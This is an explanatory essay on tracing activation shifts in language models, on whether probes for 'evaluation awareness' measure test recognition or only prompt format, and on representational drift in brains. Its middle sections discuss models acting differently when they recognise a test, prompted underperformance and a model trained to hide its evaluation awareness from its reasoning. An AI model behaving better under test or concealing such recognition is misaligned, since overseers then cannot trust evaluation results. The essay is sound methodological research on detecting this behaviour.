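When a session's activations look unusual, an engineer can find the source by rerunning it with different parts removed. Suppose a feature reads 0.90 at the end of the user's latest message. The session has a long history, some memory notes and, unknown to the engineer, a steering vector. The reruns use the same weights and serving code:

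| Run | Feature |
|---|---|
| Live session | 0.90 |
| Same last message, fresh context | 0.30 |
| Same full context, fresh instance | 0.70 |
| Same full context without the memory notes, fresh instance | 0.60 |
| Session rebuilt from the start with its vector removed | 0.70 |

The reading fell from 0.90 to 0.30 with the same last message in a fresh context, so something besides the message contributed to the original reading. It could be the history, the notes or the vector.

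The engineer has to delete the conversation history to remove its effect, because telling the model to ignore it doesn't work as well. In *Reset Is Not Recovery*, Shnaidman (2026) used simulated users who insisted on wrong answers, then tried to restore the models' original answer probabilities. Instructions and retractions that left the history in place succeeded in only two or three of 14 combinations of model and question set, while deleting or truncating the history succeeded in all 14. Success was almost guaranteed, since deletion leaves nearly the same prompt as before the pressure, but it confirms that nothing outside the context was preserving the effect.

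Deleting earlier turns can also change what a message means. "Which one would you choose?" makes little sense without the options. Tannenbaum (2026), in *Beyond the Final Prompt*, gave a model the last message of 180 conversations with and without the preceding turns, and a judge model found a material difference in an estimated 44.7% of answers. The estimate was 30.8% when a short summary replaced the history. Some of these differences may be random, because Tannenbaum sampled only one answer per condition. But an activation could also change in a fresh context because the message refers to deleted text, so the test is better suited to messages that stand alone.

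The latest message may still explain much of the drift in some conversations. Lu and colleagues simulated conversations of up to 15 turns and found that activations moved away from the default assistant manner in therapy-like and philosophical discussions. The content of the latest message predicted 53% to 77% of the variance in the position of the next reply's activations, but only 10% of the variance in their change from the previous reply. The first figure suggests that sending the same message in a fresh context would often reproduce much of the drift, but it doesn't prove this, because they did not delete the history and users had written each message in response to it. The second figure doesn't show that history dominates, because the change also depends on the position of the previous reply's activations.

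**Same full context, fresh instance.** The engineer feeds every logged token, including the memory notes, to a fresh copy with an empty cache. If the reading had returned to 0.90, within the noise floor, the tokens and the standard setup would have been enough to explain it. The reading was 0.70, so 0.20 came from something the replay did not reproduce. Before suspecting a hidden vector, the engineer should check for an incomplete log, discarded cache entries or a different software version.

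A match would not have ruled out steering altogether, because the operator might apply the same vector to every session, including the fresh instance's.

**Same context, with memory or added vectors removed.** Removing the notes lowers the replayed reading from 0.70 to 0.60, so they contribute 0.10 in this context. To test the steering vector, the engineer rebuilds the live session from its first token with steering off. The reading falls from 0.90 to 0.70, so the vector accounts for the gap between the live session and the fresh instance. If the reading had stayed at 0.90, the gap would have had another cause. Switching the vector off partway through is not enough, because its effects can persist in the cache, as Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found.

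The effects of the vector and the conversation history can depend on each other. When Lampinen and colleagues steered Gemma along a direction that normally made it answer "yes" more often, the same steering made it answer "no" more often after the chakras conversation. The engineer should therefore run the model with and without the vector, both with the history and without it, and use the four results to calculate the interaction between the vector and the history.

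## Prompt format mistaken for evaluation awareness

Activations can also differ between two sets of prompts when the model is unchanged. Safety researchers use such shifts to study evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise when it is being tested. A model that recognises a test might behave better than it does in ordinary use, which would make the results misleading. Asking the model is unreliable because the question itself suggests a test, so researchers examine its activations instead, usually by comparing those on test prompts with those on everyday prompts. But the two kinds of prompt also differ in format, and a probe may detect only the difference in format.

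### What the probe measures

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, studied Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They wrote multiple-choice questions such as whether the model knew it was undergoing an evaluation, and appended each of the two answers in turn. The probe is the direction between the average activations at the two kinds of answer:

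v = mean h(testing answer) − mean h(deployment answer)

The probe scores a new prompt by averaging the projections of its activations onto v. Nguyen and colleagues tested it on 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, each labelled as testing or deployment. Its AUC was 0.816, compared with 0.584 for prompt length and 0.598 for a count of special characters. They concluded that the probe had learned meaningful features of evaluation awareness.

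Those two baselines don't account for many other differences between the prompts. The testing prompts are synthetic multiple-choice questions and the deployment prompts are real user requests. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, trained a classifier only on the words in the same 400 prompts and got an AUC of 0.993. Words such as "choice" pointed to testing, while "write" and "message" pointed to deployment. Unlike the probe, the classifier learned from the labels, so their scores aren't directly comparable. But the result shows that a classifier can get a high AUC on these prompts without any information about the model's situation.

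Benchmark questions differ from ordinary chat in both context and format, so comparing the two gives only the combined effect. A monitoring comparison without its hybrid cells has the same limitation. Separating the effects requires ordinary requests in benchmark format and tests in chat format, which standard datasets seldom contain.

### Crossing context with format

*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, March 2026) supplied those two groups for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The benchmark questions came from three standard tests of knowledge, science and mathematics, and the ordinary requests were first messages from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations. Devbunova had another model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrite suitable ordinary requests as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems to put them into benchmark format. For tests in casual format, Devbunova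 used opening lines from MuTual, a test of reasoning about dialogue.

The benchmark questions had a median length of 248 characters, compared with 113 for the raw ShareGPT messages. Devbunova therefore sampled the messages to match the benchmark's length distribution, leaving 1,076 prompts in each of these two groups. The other two groups matched less closely. Devbunova also removed answers that DeepSeek had accidentally included in its rewrites. The probe classified 55% to 70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as evaluations before this cleanup and 94% to 95% afterwards, so the answers had partly hidden the effect of format.

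Devbunova trained one probe on the usual contrast between benchmark questions and ordinary chat, and another on all four groups. Both probes used the activation at the last token. The table gives the share of prompts each probe classified as evaluations at layer 24. Results at the other layers were similar.

| Prompts | Usual training | Training on all four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
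| Test dialogue, casual format | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Ordinary chat | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary requests, benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual probe's output followed the format in both added groups. Rewriting ordinary requests in an academic tone without changing their structure had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to the template and not to formal language.

The second probe could have succeeded by recognising where the prompts came from, although Devbunova interprets its success as evidence that it learned the evaluation context. All the casual tests were lines from MuTual, and DeepSeek had written all the benchmark-style requests. Devbunova tested the probe on held-out prompts from the same four sources, so the results can't rule out this explanation. Neither probe classified any prompt as an evaluation when tested on two collections of harmful requests used in safety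 tests, which also suggests that the second probe had not learned a general concept of testing.

Devbunova's labels describe why someone wrote a prompt, which may be impossible to infer from the prompt itself. An opening line of dialogue looks like conversation, so it would be reasonable for a model to classify it as conversation. Devbunova acknowledges that some of the datasets are proxies and that the study covers only linear probes and one model. The study does not show that the model has no representation of being evaluated.

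### Directions that follow the wording

Researchers can avoid comparing different datasets by wrapping the same task in two descriptions of the situation, but they still have to choose the descriptions. In August 2026, Noël tested how much this choice matters by writing six descriptions of an evaluation and six of ordinary deployment. One evaluation description mentioned supervisors watching a trial, and one deployment description mentioned a private chat with an ordinary person. Noël built a direction from each of the 36 possible pairs, using the same task text every time.

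If all 36 directions measured the same concept, they should be nearly identical. Across ten models, directions from the same pair of descriptions but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995. Directions from different pairs had a similarity of 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. The directions therefore depended heavily on the wording of the descriptions and hardly at all on the tasks.

A similarity of 0.37 is still far above the near-zero similarity expected between unrelated directions in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Noël attributes 27% of the variance in the directions to a part common to all pairs, 40% to the evaluation description and 32% to the deployment description. The common part could include a representation of being evaluated, but it could also reflect vocabulary or tone that the evaluation descriptions shared. Agreement among the directions therefore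 isn't enough to show what the common part represents.

### Disagreement about model size

This matters when researchers compare models. In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025) applied the probe to 15 models with 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters and reported that evaluation awareness grows with model size as a power law. They left out the Qwen models, which didn't follow the trend, citing reports that Qwen's training data contained benchmark questions.

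*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) found no such law in 11 models. In the Gemma 2 family, the best layer's AUC fell from 0.756 at 2 billion parameters to 0.586 at 27 billion. In the Qwen 2.5 family, it rose, fell and partly recovered. Two checks found no sign that memorised test questions explained the Qwen results.

Noël then showed that a researcher can obtain either trend by changing the description. The measure is how far the AUC is from 0.5 at the best layer, so an AUC of 0.69 becomes 0.19. In this table, the evaluation description is always the supervised trial, and only the deployment description changes.

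| Deployment description | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with log size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent partway through a task | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| Service called by an application | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| Private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

With only four Qwen 2.5 models, a single score can determine the correlation. The correlation of −0.82 comes almost entirely from the smallest model, since the other three have nearly the same score. However, when Noël split the test prompts in half, the slopes from the two halves had a correlation of 0.78 across the 36 pairs, so the trends were not just sampling noise.

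Of those pairs, 21 gave a positive correlation with size and 15 a negative one. Two other model families also had both signs, with positive correlations in 67% of pairs for Qwen3 and 83% for OLMo 2. Larger models therefore scored higher under most descriptions, but a study that used only one description could easily have found the opposite.

The underlying problem is an interaction between model and description, in which different descriptions rank the models differently. Noël measures how reliably a study ranks models with

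reliability = M / (M + W/k + I/n + R/(kn))

where M is the variance due to consistent differences between models, W the variance from the interaction of model and description, I the variance from the interaction of model and test prompts, and R the remaining variance. The study uses k pairs of descriptions and n sets of test prompts. A reliability of 1 would mean that the ranking depends only on the models. For the Qwen 2.5 models with one pair of descriptions, it was 0.018. Adding unlimited test prompts would raise it only to 0.021, because W was 13 times as large as I. Adding unlimited descriptions would raise it to 0.541.

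Noël attributes the disagreement between the published studies to the choice of description. The experiment shows that this choice can reverse the trend, but not that it did so in these studies. Both describe a set of 203 contrasting questions, apparently the same one. The studies also used different models, and Chaudhary and colleagues found that changing the chat template alone substantially altered one model's score. Another possible explanation comes from Noël's own analysis, in which choices that the published methods leave open, such as which tokens to average, accounted for 27.5% of the variance in scores, more than any other single source.

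### A direction with no information about evaluation

An AUC of 0.5 is too low a baseline for these probes. Multiple-choice questions and user requests differ in so many ways that even an arbitrary direction will partly separate them. Choosing the best of several dozen layers, and counting an AUC of 0.3 as equivalent to 0.7, raises the score further. Nguyen and colleagues' random control directions had an AUC of 0.517, but this was measured at a layer chosen because the real probe did best there.

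Noël built a fairer control from the question pairs that Manek released. If a_i and b_i are the activations for the two answers to question i, the control direction is

d = (1/n) Σ s_i(a_i − b_i)

where each s_i is randomly +1 or −1. Setting every s_i to +1 gives the real probe. The random signs keep the same questions, activations and choice of layers, but remove any consistent difference between testing and deployment.

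Noël calculated this control for four Qwen 2.5 models, under each of two prompt layouts in Manek's released code. The control reached 70% to 116% of the published scores. One model's published score exceeded the control's average by at least two standard deviations under one layout, and two other models' scores did so under the other. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the published score was 0.190, while the control averaged 0.220 and 0.203 under the two layouts.

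Manek also reported that the best layer moves from late in small models to early in large ones. Noël found that resampling the test prompts moved the best layer across 26% of the network in the median case and up to 83%, because many layers had nearly the same score. The shift with model size may be real, but picking the highest-scoring layer is too imprecise to establish it.

The trend reported by Chaudhary and colleagues held up better. After Noël subtracted the advantage from choosing the best layer, the correlation with size fell only from 0.600 to 0.561. Noël did not run the random-sign control on these models or test whether the trend holds under a change of description. Noël also found two score files in the released data whose layer and prompt axes appear to be swapped, and the sign of one published trend depends on which arrangement is correct.

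### When the format is real evidence

Four lettered options give a person good reason to suspect a test, and a language model might use the same evidence. A probe that responds to format could then be detecting either the model's conclusion that it is being tested or the cue that led to it. Devbunova's 94.5% counts as an error only because the requests originally came from users. A model might well represent the same request as a test when it reads it in multiple-choice form.

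Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, provide some evidence that models treat format as a cue. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on invented documents about a family of models that print § whenever they believe they are being evaluated. They then trained the model to stop discussing evaluations in its reasoning. Whether the model prints § gives each prompt a label that doesn't depend on the prompt's source. The table shows how often the model printed § when a system prompt identified the model as a member of the invented family.

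| Prompts | No further statement | Told it is an evaluation | Told it is not an evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark | 99.7% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| HarmBench, harmful requests | 5.0% | 94.3% | 0.0% |
| WildChat, user requests | 14.8% | 62.1% | 0.2% |

The multiple-choice format alone almost always produced the symbol, but a statement in the system prompt could override this effect. A detector that responded only to format would have given the same result in all three columns. The symbol also appeared more often on prompts that the original model had described as test questions in its reasoning (rank correlation 0.42).

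The training may have strengthened the link with format, because the examples with the symbol came from benchmarks and those without it came from WildChat. The model may also have followed the system prompt's statement without changing any internal judgement about its situation. The experiment therefore shows that format and evaluation can affect a model's behaviour separately, but not that a model without this training combines them in the same way.

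Donnelly and colleagues tested whether ten probes built on the original model could predict the symbol. The best had a median AUC of 0.661 across four datasets and was indistinguishable from chance on two of them. Another probe reached an AUC of 0.931 on a reasoning benchmark, but every prompt in that benchmark began with either "Answer" or "Make", and the first word alone predicted the symbol with an AUC of 0.973.

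The probe that scored 0.931 used 16 pairs of evaluation and deployment descriptions from earlier work. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) used the same construction on six other models. At the best layer, the probe separated an honesty benchmark from WildChat with an AUC above 0.7 in every model. They argue that format is unlikely to dominate the direction, because the two prompts in each pair match in style, length and topic. This matching reduces the influence of format on the direction, but the benchmark and WildChat prompts still differ in all three respects, so a direction that only partly reflects format could separate them. In Donnelly and colleagues' model, the same kind of probe had a median AUC of only 0.485 for predicting the symbol. Separating two datasets is evidently much easier than detecting whether a model recognised a particular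 prompt as a test.

In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026) compare several measures of evaluation awareness across 37 models. They conclude that models' explicit judgements about whether a prompt is a test depend mostly on benchmark format. But they also report an internal representation that doesn't depend on format and can be used to steer models with 8 billion parameters or more.

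### Interventions on the direction

Steering tests whether a direction affects behaviour, which a probe's AUC does not measure. Nguyen and colleagues instructed their model to underperform on questions about hazardous knowledge, then steered it with their probes. Steering recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy, while adding a sentence about deployment to the prompt recovered 83%. Later attempts at steering had more effect. Heidari and colleagues raised the average score for openly mentioning a test by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a 0-to-3 scale in three of the models they steered. Donnelly and colleagues raised the rate of the § symbol on HarmBench from 5.0% to 40.8% by steering.

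These results show that the directions can influence evaluation-related behaviour, but a direction may combine several things. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that steering with sycophancy-related features raised one model's evaluation awareness about as much as steering with scheming-related features. Directions built from lettered answers may also reflect the letters rather than their meanings. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) tests this by changing how the letters map to meanings while keeping the intervention fixed. The effect followed the meaning in some settings but not all.

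Controls can exclude some of these explanations. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026), a study of steering in general, compared real directions with random ones of the same length, with directions built from shuffled labels, and with directions that disrupted unrelated answers just as much. The real directions had an average effect of 0.124, and the controls had almost none. But a direction that passes these tests could still represent format, because format is a real property of the prompts and shuffling the labels also removes format differences between the groups.

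In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons that responded differently to sentences in which a model mentioned being tested than to other sentences in the same piece of reasoning. This let them choose where to intervene without comparing different prompt formats. Holding 5,000 of these neurons at their usual values cut the share of replies mentioning a test from 12.6–51.8% to at most 1.4%. The same intervention on random neurons had little effect.

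Intervening on the selected neurons also lowered an evaluation probe's score on identical text, so a change in wording could not explain the drop. Holding 30,000 selected neurons lowered the score by 1.98 before the model had begun to reason, but holding random neurons lowered it by 1.07, so more than half of the drop was not specific to the selected neurons. The intervention also made one model refuse fewer harmful requests, even in replies that never mentioned a test. About half of this decrease came from the neurons' direct contribution to a known refusal direction. A change in safety behaviour after steering is therefore weak evidence that the model changed its judgement about whether it was being tested.

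### A result that would separate the two readings

A decisive experiment would keep the format fixed and change the evidence about whether the prompt is a test. For example, a user might paste a multiple-choice question and explain that it comes from a child's homework. Another might write an ordinary request that refers to a file of expected answers for the model's reply. The two readings predict different probe scores:

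| Prompt | If the probe detects format | If it detects recognition of a test |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, no explanation | High | High |
| Multiple choice, from a child's homework | High | Lower |
| Ordinary request, no sign of a test | Low | Low |
| Ordinary request, with a file of expected answers | Low | Higher |

The researcher would need to word each explanation in many ways and test the probe on wordings that were not in its training data. Otherwise the probe might only detect words such as "homework". The probe's scores should also predict a separate label of recognition, such as the § symbol, among prompts with the same format.

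The same prompts could make the steering test more specific. If a direction represents recognition of a test, suppressing it should remove the symbol in both formats, but the model should still answer with one of the lettered options when the prompt includes them. If suppressing the direction mainly disrupts how the model handles lettered options, the direction represents format. Even if a probe failed these tests, the model might still represent evaluation along another direction or in a form that no linear probe can detect.

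## The same confound in studies of representational drift in the brain

Neuroscientists who record the same brain for weeks face a similar problem. When they present an animal with the same stimulus on different days, its neurons respond differently, and the difference grows over time. They call this representational drift. Yuan, Serences and Aoi (2026), in *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift*, describe a well-known case in mice that had already learned a maze almost perfectly. Decoders trained on one day's neural activity became less accurate on later days, much as a frozen probe can after an update.

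The usual explanation for the drift is that synapses, the connections between neurons, keep changing. Their strengths correspond roughly to a network's weights, so this explanation attributes the drift to a model change. It assumes that the brain received the same input and was in the same state each time.

### Why the same picture can be a different input

Each neuron in the primary visual cortex (V1), where the cortex first processes signals from the eyes, responds to a small patch of the visual field that moves with the eyes. A neuron that responds to the edge of a roof on Monday may receive only blank sky on Friday because the viewer looked slightly higher. The input to V1 therefore depends on both the picture and where the eyes point, so showing the same picture doesn't guarantee the same input.

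Differences in gaze can strongly affect brain activity. Borovska and de Haas (2025), in *Individual gaze shapes diverging neural representations*, tested how well a decoder trained on one person's brain activity worked on another's. Its accuracy fell sharply when people looked around freely instead of at the centre of the image, especially in early visual areas. Activity also diverged more between people whose gaze differed more. They compared people rather than days, but a change in one person's gaze over time could have a similar effect.

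Yuan and colleagues point out that researchers have found drift most often with films and natural images, which offer many places to look. Responses to simple striped patterns called gratings can stay stable for much longer. Yet studies of mice watching films often omit gaze from the analysis or reduce it to an average pupil position for each session.

### Arousal and running in mice

Behaviour can also affect neurons without changing the image on the retina. Sadeh and Clopath (2022), in *Contribution of behavioural variability to representational drift*, reanalysed recordings of 58 mice from the Allen Brain Observatory, a public collection that earlier researchers had used to document drift. Each mouse watched a 30-second film either 10 or 30 times in each of two blocks, more than an hour apart. The recordings included running speed and, for most of the analysis, pupil width, which tends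 to increase with arousal.

For each showing, Sadeh and Clopath listed every neuron's activity in each second of the film, then calculated the correlation between the lists from two showings. If C_w is the average correlation within blocks and C_b the average between blocks, then

drift index = (C_w − C_b) / (C_w + C_b)

For example, correlations of 0.8 within blocks and 0.6 between them give an index of 0.14.

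Comparing mice separated the effect of time from that of behaviour. If time caused the drift, responses should have drifted by similar amounts in all mice, however their behaviour changed. Instead, responses stayed fairly stable in mice whose behaviour changed little between blocks, and drifted most in the mice whose pupil width changed most. The relationship was weaker in one of the two datasets, where longer blocks gave behaviour more time to change within a block.

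Sadeh and Clopath then considered whether arousal might have this effect by multiplying each neuron's response to the film or by adding a separate signal. If it multiplied the response, the neurons that responded most reliably to the film should also have been the most sensitive to arousal. They found no such relationship, which favours a separate signal.

A simplified version of their model shows how an added signal can look like drift. Let a neuron's activity be s + bt, where s is its response to the film, t is its sensitivity to arousal and b is the animal's level of arousal. If s and t vary independently across neurons with equal variance, and there is no noise, the correlation between two showings is

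(1 + b₁b₂) / √((1 + b₁²)(1 + b₂²))

The correlation is 1 when arousal is equal at both showings. If arousal rises from 0 to 1 between them, the correlation falls to 0.71, even though no neuron has changed its response to the film.

The recordings from CA1, a part of the hippocampus, are an extreme example. On average, neurons there had almost no reliable response to the film, but the correlation between blocks still fell, as it did in visual cortex. A researcher who looked only at the correlations could have reported this as representational drift.

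Pupil width and running speed rose significantly between the two blocks of films but not between two blocks of gratings. This difference could explain part of the greater drift other researchers have found with natural images.

Sadeh and Clopath attribute "a significant fraction" of the apparent drift to behaviour but don't give an overall percentage. Their analysis covers two blocks on the same day, so it can't rule out changes in synapses over weeks. It also doesn't completely separate internal state from input, because in some sessions the centre of the pupil moved between blocks, which would have shifted the image on the retina.

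### Passing human gaze through a fixed network

Yuan and colleagues tested whether changes in gaze could produce drift without any change in the system that processes the image. Fourteen adults attended six sessions over an average of 21 days. In each trial, they looked at the centre of the screen, then viewed a photograph freely for five seconds while a camera tracked one eye. Each participant viewed 80 of the photographs in all six sessions.

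For each viewing, the researchers mapped how much time the participant spent looking at each part of the photograph. They compared maps using the earth mover's distance, which is the least work needed to turn one map into another by moving viewing time between locations. Work is the amount of time moved multiplied by how far it moves. They rescaled the earth mover's distances for each photograph to run from 0 to 1.

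The average distance between gaze maps rose by 0.007 for each additional session separating two viewings, so maps from sessions five apart differed by about 0.03 more than maps from neighbouring sessions. The separation between sessions explained only 0.12% of the variance in these distances. Gaze also became more concentrated as the photographs became familiar.

To check that the trend was not due to chance, Yuan and colleagues pooled each participant's fixations (periods when the eye rests on one place) for a photograph across all six sessions, shuffled them and drew new sets for each session. This kept the places where the person had looked but removed any progression over time. The slopes from 500 shuffled datasets centred on zero, and the real slope was larger than expected by chance (p = 0.004).

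They then used the gaze maps to mask the photographs. The most viewed part kept its full brightness, and the least viewed part kept 20%. They passed the masked photographs through CORnet-S, a pretrained image-recognition network with four modules based on successive areas of the primate visual system. Its weights stayed fixed. For each pair of sessions, they measured the distance between the network's activations, again rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

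| Module | Rise in activation distance per session of separation | Kernel test, grouped by image location | Kernel test, grouped by feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | 0.0041 | p < 0.05 | p = 0.06 |
| V2 | 0.0049 | p < 0.05 | p < 0.05 |
| V4 | 0.0055 | p < 0.05 | p < 0.05 |
| IT | 0.0053 | p < 0.05 | p = 0.13 |

Activations grew more dissimilar over time in all four modules. Dissimilarity did not rise systematically with masks made from shuffled gaze, and the real slope exceeded the shuffled ones in every module (p < 0.002). The kernel two-sample tests in the table, which compare the whole pattern of distances with the pattern from shuffled gaze, gave weaker support because two of the eight results were not significant.

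The network was the same in every session, so the model effect and the interaction were both zero. The experiment therefore shows that a change in gaze is sufficient to make a fixed network's activations drift, but not that gaze causes the drift seen in brains, because Yuan and colleagues recorded no neurons. The masks also only roughly imitate looking, since an eye movement shifts the whole picture across the retina, while a mask leaves every object in place and darkens some.

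It is also hard to know how much gaze could contribute to drift in brains. Because the researchers rescaled the activation distances, a slope of 0.005 can't be compared with the size of drift in neural recordings. Much of the evidence for drift comes from mice, which have no fovea (the small area of sharp vision that people point at things), so their eye movements may matter less or in different ways. Yuan and colleagues present gaze as a complement to intrinsic drift rather than a replacement for it. They expect that weight changes would probably add to the drift, although the two causes could partly cancel.

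If people look at a photograph differently because they remember it, something in the brain must have changed. The brain then helps choose its own input, much as a language model does when it writes a reply. The change in gaze is a change of input for V1, but it may be a result of learning for the brain as a whole.

### A measure that arousal does not affect

Researchers can also separate the causes by measuring something that the suspected confounder does not change. *Sensory experience steers representational drift in mouse visual cortex* (Bauer, Lewin and colleagues, 2024) measured each neuron's preferred orientation, the angle of stripes that produces its strongest response. The researchers showed moving gratings at six orientations to mice on 12 to 15 days over a month, and calculated the preferred orientation from a vector sum.

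A standard form of this calculation shows why the measure is useful. If r_k is the response to stripes at angle θ_k, the preferred orientation is half the angle of the vector

V = Σ r_k (cos 2θ_k, sin 2θ_k)

Doubling the angles makes stripes at 0° and 180° count as the same. Suppose arousal multiplies all of a neuron's responses by a positive number a and adds b to each. Because the orientations are evenly spaced, the contributions of b cancel, and V becomes aV, which points in the same direction. In the simplified model of arousal above, the correlation between showings could fall to 0.71 while every neuron kept its preferred orientation.

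Preferred orientation nevertheless drifted, by a median of about 0.3° a day. The correlation between neurons' preferred orientations on two days was 0.968 when the days were consecutive and 0.80 when they were 20 days apart. Bauer and colleagues checked that behaviour had little effect on the measure. Preferred orientation differed slightly between running and still trials in the same session, but by too little to explain the drift over several days. The result was also similar when they excluded the half of the changes most exposed to differences in running or arousal.

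A noisier recording makes the estimate of preferred orientation less precise but does not bias it towards any angle. Bauer and colleagues could therefore set a confidence threshold for individual changes, and the number of neurons whose changes passed it grew with time. This is good evidence that changes in arousal or running do not explain all of the drift in mouse V1.

They also fitted mice with goggles that let through only one orientation. After four weeks, preferred orientations had moved towards the one the mice could see. The total drift was about the same, but its direction had changed. Past inputs had therefore changed how the brain responded to the test gratings, as training data changes a network.

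Even a shift in this measure doesn't prove that synapses changed. In *Representational drift without synaptic plasticity*, Haimerl and Machens (2025) simulated 2,592 neurons with fixed synaptic weights and varied only their excitability, or how easily each one fires. Preferred orientations drifted about as much as they do in mouse visual cortex. When one neuron becomes less excitable, it inhibits its neighbours less, and their preferred orientations shift towards its own. The measure is insensitive to a change that affects all of a neuron's responses in the same way, but the reduced inhibition affects responses to some orientations more than others. Random changes in excitability alone would not explain why the goggles gave the drift a direction.

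### Two measures that disagree

*Representations in human primary visual cortex drift over time* (Roth and Merriam, 2023) shows how a second measure can help locate a change. Roth and Merriam used brain scans of eight people who viewed thousands of photographs in at least 30 sessions over about a year. For each small volume of V1, they fitted a model for each session that predicted the volume's response from the photograph, then tested each model on the other sessions.

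They scored the predictions with correlation, which ignores differences in average level and scale, and with cross-validated R², which counts those differences as errors. If a model predicts responses of 1, 2 and 3 and the real ones are 3, 4 and 5, the correlation is 1 but R² is −5.

In all eight people, R² fell as the sessions grew further apart, but correlation did not. Subtracting each session's average response removed the decline, while equalising the variance did not, so the drift was mainly in the baseline level of activity. The pattern of similarities between photographs, as estimated from the fitted models, also stayed stable.

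These results don't count against gaze or arousal as an explanation. Roth and Merriam suggest that people may have become less aroused as they got used to the scanner, which could have changed the baseline. Participants were told to look at the centre, but some probably moved their eyes, and the eye-tracking data were too poor to check. Because correlation ignores the baseline, it can't show whether arousal or synapses changed it, and a stable correlation is not evidence that the brain stayed the same.

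### Drift after accounting for behaviour

Other researchers record behaviour and remove its estimated contribution to neural activity. Peters, Hope and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinated Representational Drift Across the Mouse Cortex*, followed six mice in a figure-8 maze for 47 days. The similarity of neural activity between sessions decayed roughly as e^(−t/τ), where t is the number of sessions between them and τ was about 9.5. After they removed the activity associated with position, speed, acceleration and force, τ rose to about 11.4, so the drift was slower but still present. It was also similar at every point in the maze, whereas behaviour changed mainly at particular points.

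This correction covers only the behaviour that Peters and colleagues recorded, which did not include gaze or pupil width. They also moved the reward to the other side of the maze after the tenth session, so the task was not completely constant.

*Hippocampal representations drift in stable multisensory environments* (2025) reports an experiment that controlled the input more tightly, using virtual reality to make what mice sensed highly reproducible. Drift still occurred, and differences in the surroundings or in behaviour had no detectable effect on the rate of drift. More excitable neurons drifted less, which suggests that excitability matters in real brains as well as in simulations.

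But experimenters can't hold a brain area's input constant just by controlling the surroundings, because that input includes signals from other areas. In *The dentate gyrus controls hippocampal representational drift*, GoodSmith, Madar and colleagues (2025) inhibited cells in the dentate gyrus, which lies upstream of CA1, and drift in CA1 fell markedly. Some of what looks like a change within CA1 may therefore depend on the signals it receives, even when the animal's surroundings stay the same.

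### What carries over to artificial networks

In a language model, nothing like gaze comes between the recorded input and the first layer, so a log of the exact tokens captures the whole input. The attention mechanism gives some tokens more influence than others, but it does so inside the function f. Software may crop or resize a picture before it enters an image network, so the engineer should log the processed version.

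Neuroscientists can't replay inputs through an earlier version of a brain, because they can't save a copy of it. An engineer who can replay traffic through a saved model doesn't need to estimate how much of a shift came from behaviour or look for a measure that behaviour doesn't affect.

The biological evidence for intrinsic drift does not carry over to deployed networks. Synapses and excitability change all the time, but a deployed network's weights stay the same until someone updates them, unless the network keeps learning in use. If its activations on identical tokens shift by more than the noise floor, the shift therefore has a specific cause rather than coming from a gradual background process.

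Measures that a confounder doesn't affect can still help when the old network is no longer available. In the chat and code example, the average activation on code was originally 0.6 higher than the average on chat. Neither changing the share of code nor adding the same steering vector to every activation at the monitored layer affects this difference. The update that raised the response to code from 0.8 to 1.2 increases it to 1.0, so the engineer could rule out both a change in the mix and a uniform steering vector as the sole cause from the tagged activations alone.

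A shift in the mix of prompts within a tag could still change the difference, so the engineer should check how much the difference varied before the update. Bauer and colleagues similarly checked their measure by comparing running and still trials.
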